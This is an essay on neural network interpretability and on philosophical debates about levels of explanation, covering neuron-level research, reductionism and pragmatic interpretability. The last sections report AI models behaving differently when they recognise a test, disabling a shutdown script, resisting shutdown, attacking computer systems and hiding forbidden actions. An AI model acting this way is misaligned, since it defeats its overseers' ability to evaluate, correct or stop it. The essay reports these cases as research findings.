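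### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems by taking apart the weights rather than the activations. They write the network's complete set of weights as a sum,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

in which every component P is as large as the network itself. The components have to add up to the original weights. On any one input, the network should give nearly the same output using as few of them as possible. Each one should also be simple, which roughly means that it involves few independent directions.

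In the three-feature example, the weights into the two units form a grid with a column for each feature. The natural split has three components, one for each feature. Each component contains that feature's column, with zeros in the rest of the grid, and the later weights that use the feature. When only A is on, deleting the components for B and C doesn't change the output. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered splits of this kind from toy networks, including one that stored more features than it had units.

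This is probably the purest form of the part-by-part view, since the parts are pieces of the weights and add up to all of them. It also allows a single weight to belong to several mechanisms, which a list of neurons doesn't. But the method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and toy networks are much simpler than language models. Requiring the pieces to add up also does very little to identify the right ones, because there are infinitely many ways to write a grid of numbers as a sum. The choice among them depends on preferences for few components and simple ones, which are reasonable but come from the researchers' idea of what a mechanism is.

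Another response is to train networks that are easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, these models contained small, understandable circuits that were enough to produce the behaviour. This result fits the suspicion from ARC's tiny networks that some of the disorder comes from how people train networks, but the method doesn't help with models that already exist.

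### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case against neurons, withdrew it in October 2026. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata says the last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret because the architecture was flawed and the tools were weak. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

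In the more telling experiment, Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the small ones should have the most confusing neurons, but Cammarata found them about as legible as the large ones. Their neurons covered broader concepts, so that one neuron handled many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This is good evidence against superposition as the main explanation for confusing neurons in InceptionV1. However, the experiment covered only one family of image classifiers, and whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is a matter of judgement.

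Cammarata also re-examined the example that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where the network seemed to store a car feature by spreading it across a set of dog neurons. No later neuron uses that combination, so Cammarata now thinks the network wasn't storing a car feature there. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. A neuron starts with one job during training and grows related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its jobs unrelated. The difference between the two accounts matters a great deal for the part-by-part view, because knowing one of a neuron's jobs gives you a good clue to the others under recursive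 generalization but tells you almost nothing about them under superposition.

A neuron in a current language model computes two weighted sums of its input. It passes one sum through a function whose output stays near zero unless the sum is positive. This output acts as a gate, and the neuron multiplies it by the other sum to get its activation, a. The neuron then adds a·w to a running total that all the layers share, where w is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers. Since a can be positive or negative, one neuron can change the total in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles and counts separately.

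In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions in a footnote that these shares depend on where the auditor sets the thresholds. If weak activations count, a neuron for the Titanic also covers other voyages and steam engines. The shares also depend on whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. Cammarata says the score is only a rough guide and that reviewers felt lost without a number. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used different models, tools and standards, so the two figures are not directly comparable as a measure of progress.

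A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

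Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only the description, a judge model correctly distinguished a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. That test is fairly easy, because random text is usually unrelated to what activates the neuron. The agents also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is much harder to do with a description made up after the fact.

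Neurons had been regaining support before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely using neurons as using sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so its output is consistent even though its unrelated inputs make it look polysemantic.

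Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers an older worry that each layer might use its own code. Facts were a harder case because making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons mostly stood for things related to the fact.

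Some of the evidence counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and reports that the components were more faithful and easier for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its neurons may be messy for the reasons Cammarata gives, but the result still shows that a neuron isn't automatically the best part to start from.

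### What could a percentage of understanding measure?

In response to the essay, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the public was getting an unrealistic picture of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, which did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but no large change to the big picture. All three replies appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

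Potts had a point in October, when the language-model evidence was a preliminary audit in what Cammarata called a working hypothesis. The November studies replaced a good part of the hunch with measurements. They do less to answer Hilton, because the 90% and 0.01% figures are shares of different things and could both be right. Cammarata counts poles that have one main job. A neuron can have one job that nobody has described, and even a well-described neuron has thousands of connections that still need explaining. ARC also wants explanations that predict a network's accuracy, and it had not finished explaining a network of 432 weights by that standard.

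One could instead measure how much of the model's performance survives when a description replaces the part it describes. Tigges and colleagues did this by switching a neuron off and having a simulation, based only on the written description, supply its strong activations. The simulation undid 73% of the damage it could have undone. This is a better measure than counting labels, since a vague label will score badly. But average loss can hide large failures on a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rare ability, and the loss on those tokens quadruples. If all tokens start with about the same loss, the average rises by only 0.3%, even though that ability might be the one a safety team most wanted to understand.

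Percentages also don't show how many neurons there are to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous post, applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, each token in the largest model would still pass through more than 8,000 unexplained neurons. The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one always-on sub-network untouched, and that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when that sub-network is included. A larger model can therefore look cleaner by percentage while leaving more neurons to explain, though these figures don't show that the neurons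 are hard to read.

Errors can also build up along a chain of neurons. If a computation ran through 100 neurons and each description had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 0.6%. In real networks, a few mistakes may not matter, because many neurons often influence the result in the same direction. How much the mistakes matter depends on how the neurons work together, which can't be determined by examining each one separately.

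Any such score also depends on the text used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on gibberish, malicious prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The paper also proposes comparing explanations with a simple baseline, which is how well someone could predict the model's behavior from reading the prompt alone. A description of the Titanic neuron adds little if it only lets someone predict that the model will discuss ships when asked about ships. A percentage is useful for comparing two methods on the same model, text and rules, but it has no agreed meaning as a measure of how much of a network people understand, whether the figure is 0.01% or 90%.

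### Where taking apart can stop

If an explanation has to come from the parts, someone has to decide when a part is small enough. Philosophers of biology describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce something, and each part may have a mechanism of its own. Williams and colleagues, drawing on Carl Craver, give the example of a brain cell firing, which is one step in a larger mechanism and can itself be explained by ion channels opening and closing. Machamer, Darden and Craver argued in 2000 that such explanations "bottom out" wherever a field reaches parts that it can take for granted. A neuroscientist may therefore stop at the ion channel, even though a chemist would want to know how it works.

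Neural networks are unusual because people already understand their lowest level: below the neuron there are only multiplications and additions. An explanation can therefore always go further down, and it is sensible to stop when more detail no longer changes the account of the larger mechanism. Researchers can test for this by replacing a part with its description and checking whether the rest of the network behaves as before. By that test, the 73% figure from Tigges and colleagues suggests that a short description of a neuron is a decent place to stop for its strong activations, but that some detail below the description still matters.

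Williams and colleagues think the right level of explanation depends on the researcher's goals, and they say the same about the choice of parts. They would judge a set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The dispute between neurons and dictionary features would then be partly about purposes. Regardless of purpose, neurons are real units of the computation because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas a dictionary direction comes from a second round of training. Whether neurons are also convenient units of explanation is an empirical question, and on current evidence they are in many cases.

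Williams and colleagues add that researchers can't identify a part's function without looking at the larger behaviour it contributes to. Recent work on neurons supports this. An automated tool looked only at the preceding text, so it reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions and missed that the neuron often becomes active when the next word is "boat". Shone and Dunlap made sense of the "John" neuron by looking at the answers it helped to produce. In practice, researchers start with some idea of what the network is doing and use the parts to test it. This is a weaker demand than building everything up from the parts, but it keeps the strict version's valuable requirement that higher-level explanations be tested against what happens inside the network.

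### Naming the parts and explaining how they work together

Even a perfect list of a network's parts can fail to explain what the network does. In the counting network, "how many inputs are on" accurately describes the first middle unit, and "both inputs are on" describes the second. Both labels stay accurate when an engineer changes the −2 to −1, which turns the network into an "at least one" detector, so the labels can't explain why the two versions behave differently.

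Adding the connections solves this for nine numbers, but the problem quickly gets harder. Every part of the six-part toy network from Hadad and colleagues has an exact, simple label, but studying the parts one at a time would not reveal that four of them cancel out. Neurons in a language model can combine in many more ways, because each one reads from and adds to a running total that the others also use. Language models also have attention layers, which carry information from one word to another and contain no neurons of the kind that Cammarata and Goodfire count, so a complete catalogue of neurons would leave these layers unexplained.

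The same gap appears when a real model recalls facts. Shone and Dunlap could interpret many of the neurons that contribute to a fact. To explain why the model gives that answer and not a plausible alternative, we would also need to know how the contributions add up, which of them could fail without changing the answer, and what the attention layers added. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. Arora and colleagues use circuit tracing to study the connections directly, and Tigges and colleagues sort each neuron's activity by the circuits it takes part in, so these researchers know that labeling neurons isn't enough.

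An explanation of how the parts fit together usually describes their organisation and leaves out much of the detail about the parts. For example, the explanation "count, then correct" mentions neither of the counting network's middle units, and it would still be true if an engineer rebuilt the network with four middle units instead of two.

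## The view from the special sciences: higher-level explanations stand on their own

Many philosophers of science would deny that "count, then correct" is a sketch that still needs filling in, although someone who wants every explanation built from parts will see it that way. Biology, psychology and economics are special sciences, meaning sciences other than fundamental physics, and their explanations seem good even though nobody has rewritten them in terms of particles. If they are good, an account of a network's algorithm or beliefs might also be good without a translation into weights.

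### A square peg and a round hole

The best-known example comes from Hilary Putnam's essay *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975). In the version that Sober (1999) discusses in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, a wooden board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg's sides are shorter than those of the square hole, but its diagonal of about 1.33 inches is too long for the round one.

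Someone with enough computing power could get the same answer by listing every atom in the peg and the board and calculating what happens on every possible approach. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, or no explanation at all. Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* quotes the underlying principle that being able to deduce a system's behaviour from its particles doesn't mean being able to explain it from them. The calculation covers only one peg and one board, while the geometry covers every rigid peg and board of those sizes and shows what would have to change for the peg to fit. A laboratory that runs a network to find out what it will do is likewise deducing the output one case at a time.

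The geometric explanation depends on the peg and the board staying rigid. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, points out that the particle account explains why they are rigid, and also covers cases where the peg crumbles or the board splits. So the higher-level explanation works within limits, and people usually need the lower-level explanation to find those limits.

### Why physics has no word for money

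Putnam's example concerns a single event. Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that the laws of the special sciences don't reduce to those of physics either. Suppose economists have a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. On the standard account, reducing this law to physics takes three further laws:

S₁ ⇔ P₁, S₂ ⇔ P₂, P₁ → P₂

The first two are "bridge laws", which match each economic category to a physical one, and the last is an ordinary law of physics. Fodor's argument that such laws are usually unavailable goes roughly as follows:

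1. The kinds of a science are the categories that appear in its laws. Some objects have moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law is about such events, so they are not a kind.
2. Reduction requires a physical kind for every kind in the special science. The match has to be a law, so it must hold for every possible case and not just the cases that happen to occur.
3. Economists can make true generalizations about money. Gresham's law, for example, implies that if two coins have the same official value but one contains less silver, people will spend that one and keep the other.
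4. Payments have nothing interesting in common physically. One person hands over strings of shell beads, another hands over dollar bills, and another signs a cheque.
5. A physical description of all payments would therefore be a huge list joined by "or", and such a list is not a kind. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but Fodor denies that "sunlight on plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat" is a law.

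Economics therefore doesn't reduce to physics, even though every payment is a physical event. Fodor thinks many scientists accept reduction only because they confuse it with the much weaker claim that every event their sciences describe is physical. Psychology doesn't reduce to physics either, since brains and computers of many designs might be in the same psychological state. Similarly, each instance of a language model representing a plural subject is some pattern of activations, but it doesn't follow that anyone could define "represents a plural subject" in terms of weights and activations for all models.

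The argument also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Each physical form of S₁ leads to its own physical result, and occasionally that result isn't a form of S₂. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no general law left. A few exceptions don't refute a higher-level account of a network. But Fodor expects scientists to explain exceptions at a lower level, so anyone worried about a model's rare failures has good reason to look there too.

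Fodor also argues that special sciences exist because of "the way the world is put together", not only because people can't keep track of all the particles. If he is right, a being that could hold every weight of a network in mind would still miss something if it had no concept of the algorithm, so short explanations have value beyond making up for limited human memory. Fodor still gave lower-level research the job of finding the mechanisms that make higher-level laws hold, and a researcher who traces circuits could accept that description of the work.

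### When further detail makes no difference

Fodor's argument leaves open which level best explains a particular effect. *Proportionality* (2021) describes an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo even thinks the claim about scarlet is false. "Because it was coloured" would be too general, as Sophie ignores blue. A cause is proportional to its effect when it is specific enough to make the difference and no more specific than that.

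The philosopher James Woodward gives a related condition, called conditional irrelevance, that scientists can test by intervention. Take an effect E, a higher-level variable U that influences it, and some lower-level details L:

L is irrelevant to E, given U, if changing L while keeping U fixed makes no difference to E.

In the counting network, U is how many inputs are on, L is which ones are on, and E is the output. Switching from (0, 1) to (1, 0) changes L but not U, and E stays at 1. Changing U to 0 or 2 changes E.

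The condition always applies to a particular effect. In a language model, if the plural-subject feature is on, many other differences between sentences might not affect whether the next verb is singular or plural, but they would still strongly affect which verb the model produces. So it makes little sense to ask for the right level of explanation for a whole network.

Woodward later accepted that a complete physical description can also satisfy proportionality, so his reason for preferring higher-level variables is partly practical, because nobody ever has that description. This reason is weaker for neural networks, where researchers have all the weights. They can still use conditional irrelevance to identify which details of the weights they can ignore when explaining a particular effect.

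### Kim's jade argument

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, thought that Fodor's argument worked against Fodor's own conclusion. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) uses the example of jade, which is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and all were green, but the records show that every piece was jadeite. These samples are excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but they don't support the claim that jade in general is green, because they give no reason to expect that nephrite is. "Jade is green" is therefore two separate laws joined together.

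Block gives a medical version. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. They all also belong to the group of people who have arthritis or lupus. If doctors could generalize across that group, they would have evidence that ibuprofen helps with lupus without treating any lupus patients.

Kim then turns to pain, which might depend on one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and another in Martians. If these states have as little in common as Fodor supposes, pain is like jade. Fodor could insist that the long list of physical states can appear in laws, but then scientists could use the list to reduce psychology. If the list can't appear in laws, Kim argues, neither can pain, because pain occurs exactly when one of the listed states does. Kim concludes that there is no general science of pain, only a science of human pain, another of reptile pain and so on, each of which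 reduces to the physiology of the creatures it covers.

This argument barely weakens explanations of a single network. Kim allows local reductions, so researchers could identify "the subject is plural" with a direction in one model's activations and look for regularities in that model. They would have to be more careful about applying their results to other models. Suppose a thousand experiments show that strengthening a feature for caution stops one model from giving dangerous advice. By Kim's reasoning, those experiments are no evidence about a model whose caution works differently inside, even if the two models behave alike.

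Fodor replied that only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, whereas there is no fixed list of physical states that could be pain. Block thinks this weakens Fodor's position, because an open-ended list is an even poorer basis for prediction. Block himself replies that the physical states probably have more in common than Kim assumes. The laws of nature don't allow just any structure to think and talk. Evolution, learning and design also push different systems towards similar solutions. For example, eyes have evolved more than once, and children learn fractions from different lessons.

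Block adds that evolution shapes what a thing does much more than what it is made of, so the similarities that evolution alone produces may be shallow. Pens have a lot in common, but there are no deep scientific laws of pens. Similarities go deeper when a task is hard and few designs can do it. Training is like evolution in this respect, because it rewards correct outputs however the network produces them. Block's reasoning therefore gives some reason to expect shared algorithms on hard tasks, but only experiments can show whether differently trained networks have them.

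### Is there anything left for higher-level causes to do?

Kim also argues that when a physical state realizes a mental state, that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. Any other powers would have to appear from nowhere at the higher level and interfere with the physics. Similarly, a network's weights and input determine its activations, which seems to leave nothing for the plural-subject feature to cause.

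Like the objection from supervenience, this reasoning would make the weights redundant too. Yablo has a better reply. He holds that a property and a more specific version of it don't compete to be the cause. The target is red because it is scarlet, so we don't have to choose between its redness and its scarlet colour as the cause of Sophie's peck, as we might between two people when asking which of them pushed a car. We can accept everything Kim says about a single instance and still need the higher-level term to say which changes would have altered the result. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) develops a version of proportionality along these lines, in which special-science properties can be causes in their own right.

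This reply works well for a feature defined as a pattern of activations, because the feature is a less specific description of the network's state. It is harder to apply to beliefs, because nobody has yet specified which activation patterns would count as a given belief. We therefore can't assume that the belief is related to them as red is to scarlet.

### Sober's defence of detail

Elliott Sober accepts that higher-level explanations can be good but denies that they are better. Suppose cigarettes contain one of two cancer-causing ingredients, A₁ or A₂. A smoker's risk is then an average of the risks from each, weighted by how common they are:

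Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) · Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) · Pr(A₂ | smoking)

If ingredient A₁ gives a 20% risk of cancer, A₂ gives 5%, and half of smokers inhale A₁ while the other half inhale A₂, the risk for smokers in general is 12.5%. This figure is true of the group but doesn't match the risk for anyone whose ingredient is known. The two ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. Any cancer researcher would therefore want the chemical explanation, though Putnam's argument implies that it is terrible.

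Sober considers generality and depth both virtues in an explanation, and he thinks choosing between them is a matter of taste. He adds that a complete physical description of a system determines the probabilities of everything it might do next, so adding higher-level facts doesn't change them. Higher-level descriptions usually don't determine these probabilities, because adding physical facts often changes them.

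The choice may depend less on taste than Sober suggests, because researchers can often test whether a given question requires the extra detail. Once we know the peg's rigidity, size and shape, its atoms make no further difference to whether it fits. They are conditionally irrelevant to that question, though they are relevant to why the peg is rigid. In the smoking example, the ingredient still affects the risk even when we know that someone smokes, so it is not conditionally irrelevant.

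### Why temperature and pressure work

Loewer (2009) took the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question that Fodor asked in replying to Kim. Fodor admitted that he didn't know the answer. For gases, physicists do know why a higher-level description works. A few litres of air contain about 10²³ molecules, and specifying the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. Yet the pressure p depends almost entirely on the volume V, the number of molecules N and the temperature T:

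pV = NkT

where k is a constant. This works because pressure is the combined effect of a huge number of tiny impacts. If N contributions vary independently, the random variation in their total, as a share of that total, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. With 100 contributions it is about 10%, and with 10²³ it is about three parts in a trillion.

Collisions also keep changing each molecule's speed and direction, so the gas soon loses almost every usable trace of how it started. They move energy around without changing the total, so a quantity tied to energy, such as temperature, remains useful. With V, N and T fixed, nearly every arrangement of the molecules gives the same pressure. The molecules could in principle all head for the same wall at once, but this is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

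Some neuroscientists infer that because a gas has a compact description, the brain should have one too. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails because gas atoms of the same type are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of experiences going back to birth. A trained network has the same problem, because its weights carry the effects of its training. Even in the counting network, the weights into the output unit are not interchangeable. Swapping the 1 and the −2 changes the output for (0, 1) from 1 to −2.

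Strictly speaking, the parts don't have to be identical for averaging to work. Air is a mixture of nitrogen, oxygen and other gases, and the 1/√N rule holds for many kinds of unlike quantities. There need to be many contributions, with none large enough to dominate. The effect also has to depend on their total, and not on which part contributed what. Most importantly, the contributions have to be close to independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ and each contribution has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their average is

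σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second does not. With a million contributions and a correlation of only 0.01, the average varies about as much as it would with 100 independent ones.

Before training, a wide network with random weights meets these conditions quite well. The total input to each unit roughly follows a bell curve, which two numbers can describe. But the network can't do anything useful yet. Training adjusts the weights together so that particular combinations matter, which breaks the independence that averaging requires. Averages over a great many cases, such as a model's error on millions of tokens, may stay predictable after training, but they don't explain how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. Lillicrap and Kording are therefore right that the success of gas physics is not a good reason to expect a compact account of a trained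 network's algorithms.

### Sciences whose parts are not interchangeable

Physiologists can explain a good deal about organs as different as hearts and kidneys, and economists can do the same for businesses as different as banks and bakeries. Sober points to evolutionary biology, where well-confirmed models use the concept of fitness. A thick coat may make one animal fitter and good eyesight another, but the models work without mentioning either trait.

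Computers are probably a closer comparison. Block notes that if a bug in a program causes an error, the same explanation applies to every computer that runs the program, whatever its hardware. We don't derive the program by averaging over the hardware. A circuit that stores one bit might use 4 volts for "off" and 7 for "on". It passes through intermediate voltages when switching but settles at one of the two, so small variations don't affect the program. Engineers designed the circuit to do this. The body also corrects many small disturbances, for example by sweating when it gets too hot.

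These sciences show that higher-level explanations don't require interchangeable parts. Details can stop mattering because they average out, or because something in the system corrects them or filters them out. This answers part of Lillicrap and Kording's objection, but it doesn't show that trained networks correct or filter out details in this way. Engineers test their circuits, and evolution tends to remove animals whose hearts stop after a slight disturbance. Training applies some similar pressure. A language model has to produce plural verbs after many different plural subjects, which rewards it for having an internal state that doesn't depend on the other differences between those subjects. But it could also produce the right verbs with many overlapping partial rules, and ARC's network of 432 weights suggests that training sometimes produces something closer to this.

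### Interpretability from the top down

Andy Zou and colleagues brought this way of thinking into interpretability in 2023, when they introduced representation engineering, the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. To find a pattern for honesty, researchers can give a model many pairs of prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one, and record the activations in a layer. In a simple version of the method, they then compute a direction:

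d = average activations for honest prompts − average activations for dishonest prompts

They can monitor honesty by measuring how far new activations point along d, and try to increase honesty by adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs.

Averaging does help here, because differences between prompts other than honesty tend to cancel, provided they aren't correlated with honesty. If the dishonest prompts also tend to be ruder, d will partly represent politeness. If adding d makes the model more honest, then something along d influences honesty, but the rest of the model's state may matter too. To test whether it does, researchers would have to keep the activations fixed along d, vary them in other directions, and see whether the model stays equally honest. An engineer who just wants a more honest model might not need this test, but it matters much more to someone who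 claims to have found what the model's honesty consists of.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the field to the history of psychology. In the 1950s most academic psychologists were behaviourists, who explained what people do through stimuli and responses, not internal mental states. They struggled to explain language learning, problem-solving and working memory, and in the 1960s many psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that use them. Davies and Khakzar think most research on deep learning is still behaviourist, and that mechanistic interpretability could bring about a similar change.

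Davies and Khakzar divide the new work into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. A semantic example is the hypothesis that BERT, an early language model, handles surface features of text in its first layers, then grammar, then meaning. This hypothesis describes the whole network without mentioning any particular weight. Davies and Khakzar consider both kinds of work a complement to the study of behaviour, not a replacement for it.

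The historical comparison is imperfect. Psychologists in the 1960s could observe very little inside a living human brain, so they had to build theories of memory and language mostly from behaviour. Interpretability researchers can record every activation, so they have less excuse for ignoring the lower level, even if Fodor is right that its terms aren't the best ones for the explanation.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) accept that psychological categories don't reduce to physical ones, but deny that psychologists can therefore ignore the physical details. They use chess as an example. People can play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a screen, so no physical property defines a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game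 can learn from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Interpretability researchers are like the person watching, because nobody wrote down the rules that a network learned.

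## The practical view: an explanation counts if it can be used

On the practical view, people should judge an explanation of a network by what it lets them predict, detect or change. The explanation can be about weights, features or beliefs, as long as it helps. Similarly, someone who only wants to bet on a chess game doesn't need to work out all the rules. It may be enough to notice that the player with more pieces usually wins.

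### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer networks completely. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations using only a few features. The error fell, but nobody knew how useful that reduction was.

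The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that autoencoders are useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

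Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles to complete reverse engineering. Autoencoders still leave part of the activations unexplained. When researchers disable one component of a model, others may compensate, which hides what the disabled component normally does. Models now hold long conversations and use tools, so a full account of their behaviour would have to cover much more. Networks designed to be readable still look too expensive to build at the scale of the leading models.

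Their main example of success needed very little understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions), the rate was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. As in representation engineering, researchers computed a difference in activations, in this case between just two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%, even though they did not know how the model recognised a test.

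The DeepMind team now recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals with future ones. The team thinks artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so it especially values research that would be useful in that time. One commenter on the announcement objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagree among themselves about how many. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, makes a related objection that a field can't keep separate scores for understanding and intervention, because the one that is easier to measure will come to dominate.

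A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more attention to research that is likely to help with safety within 18 months, and to describing "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". For instance, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into ordinary sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

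Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now needs. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce.

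DeepMind's team acknowledges giving up on complete reverse engineering, but it calls such work one bet among several and doesn't argue that everyone should stop. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic still hope to read a network as people read a program. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), they searched a one-layer model for connections that are useless or harmful and exist only because features share directions. Such connections can be large, so a person who assumed that every large weight mattered would be misled by links that play no part in the model's computation.

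### Control without understanding

Nanda and colleagues sum up the Sonnet experiment with "Partial understanding sufficed", a claim about what the job required. They don't call the result a new kind of understanding, and they say the researchers used the model's internals mainly "for control, not understanding". They also treat a successful prediction as evidence that a hypothesis about a model is right, but they don't say that predicting successfully is all it means to be right.

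Nanda and colleagues make one claim about networks themselves. They think networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's picture, though Nanda and colleagues say their change of direction doesn't depend on this view. Lindsey's reasons for more safety work likewise don't settle whether a description of a model's "thinking" is correct. The claim that a usable explanation automatically counts as understanding is therefore stronger than any that either team makes.

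The Sonnet experiment shows that researchers can change a model's behaviour without knowing why it changed. Misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8% when they subtracted the difference. The subtraction may have stopped the model from treating the scenario as a test, revealing how it would behave in real use. Or it may have disturbed something related to misbehaviour and so caused the misbehaviour itself. Only the first explanation gives a reason to worry about ordinary use. Nanda and colleagues think the second is probably wrong, but say researchers must check for it.

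In another DeepMind experiment, researchers found a usable explanation without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer where it could disable the script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

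That explanation belongs on the top rung of the ladder, and it supported both a prediction and a remedy. But it may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same instruction. Kim's argument about jade gives a reason to expect this, since models that behave alike may do so for different reasons.

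### Understanding as a skill

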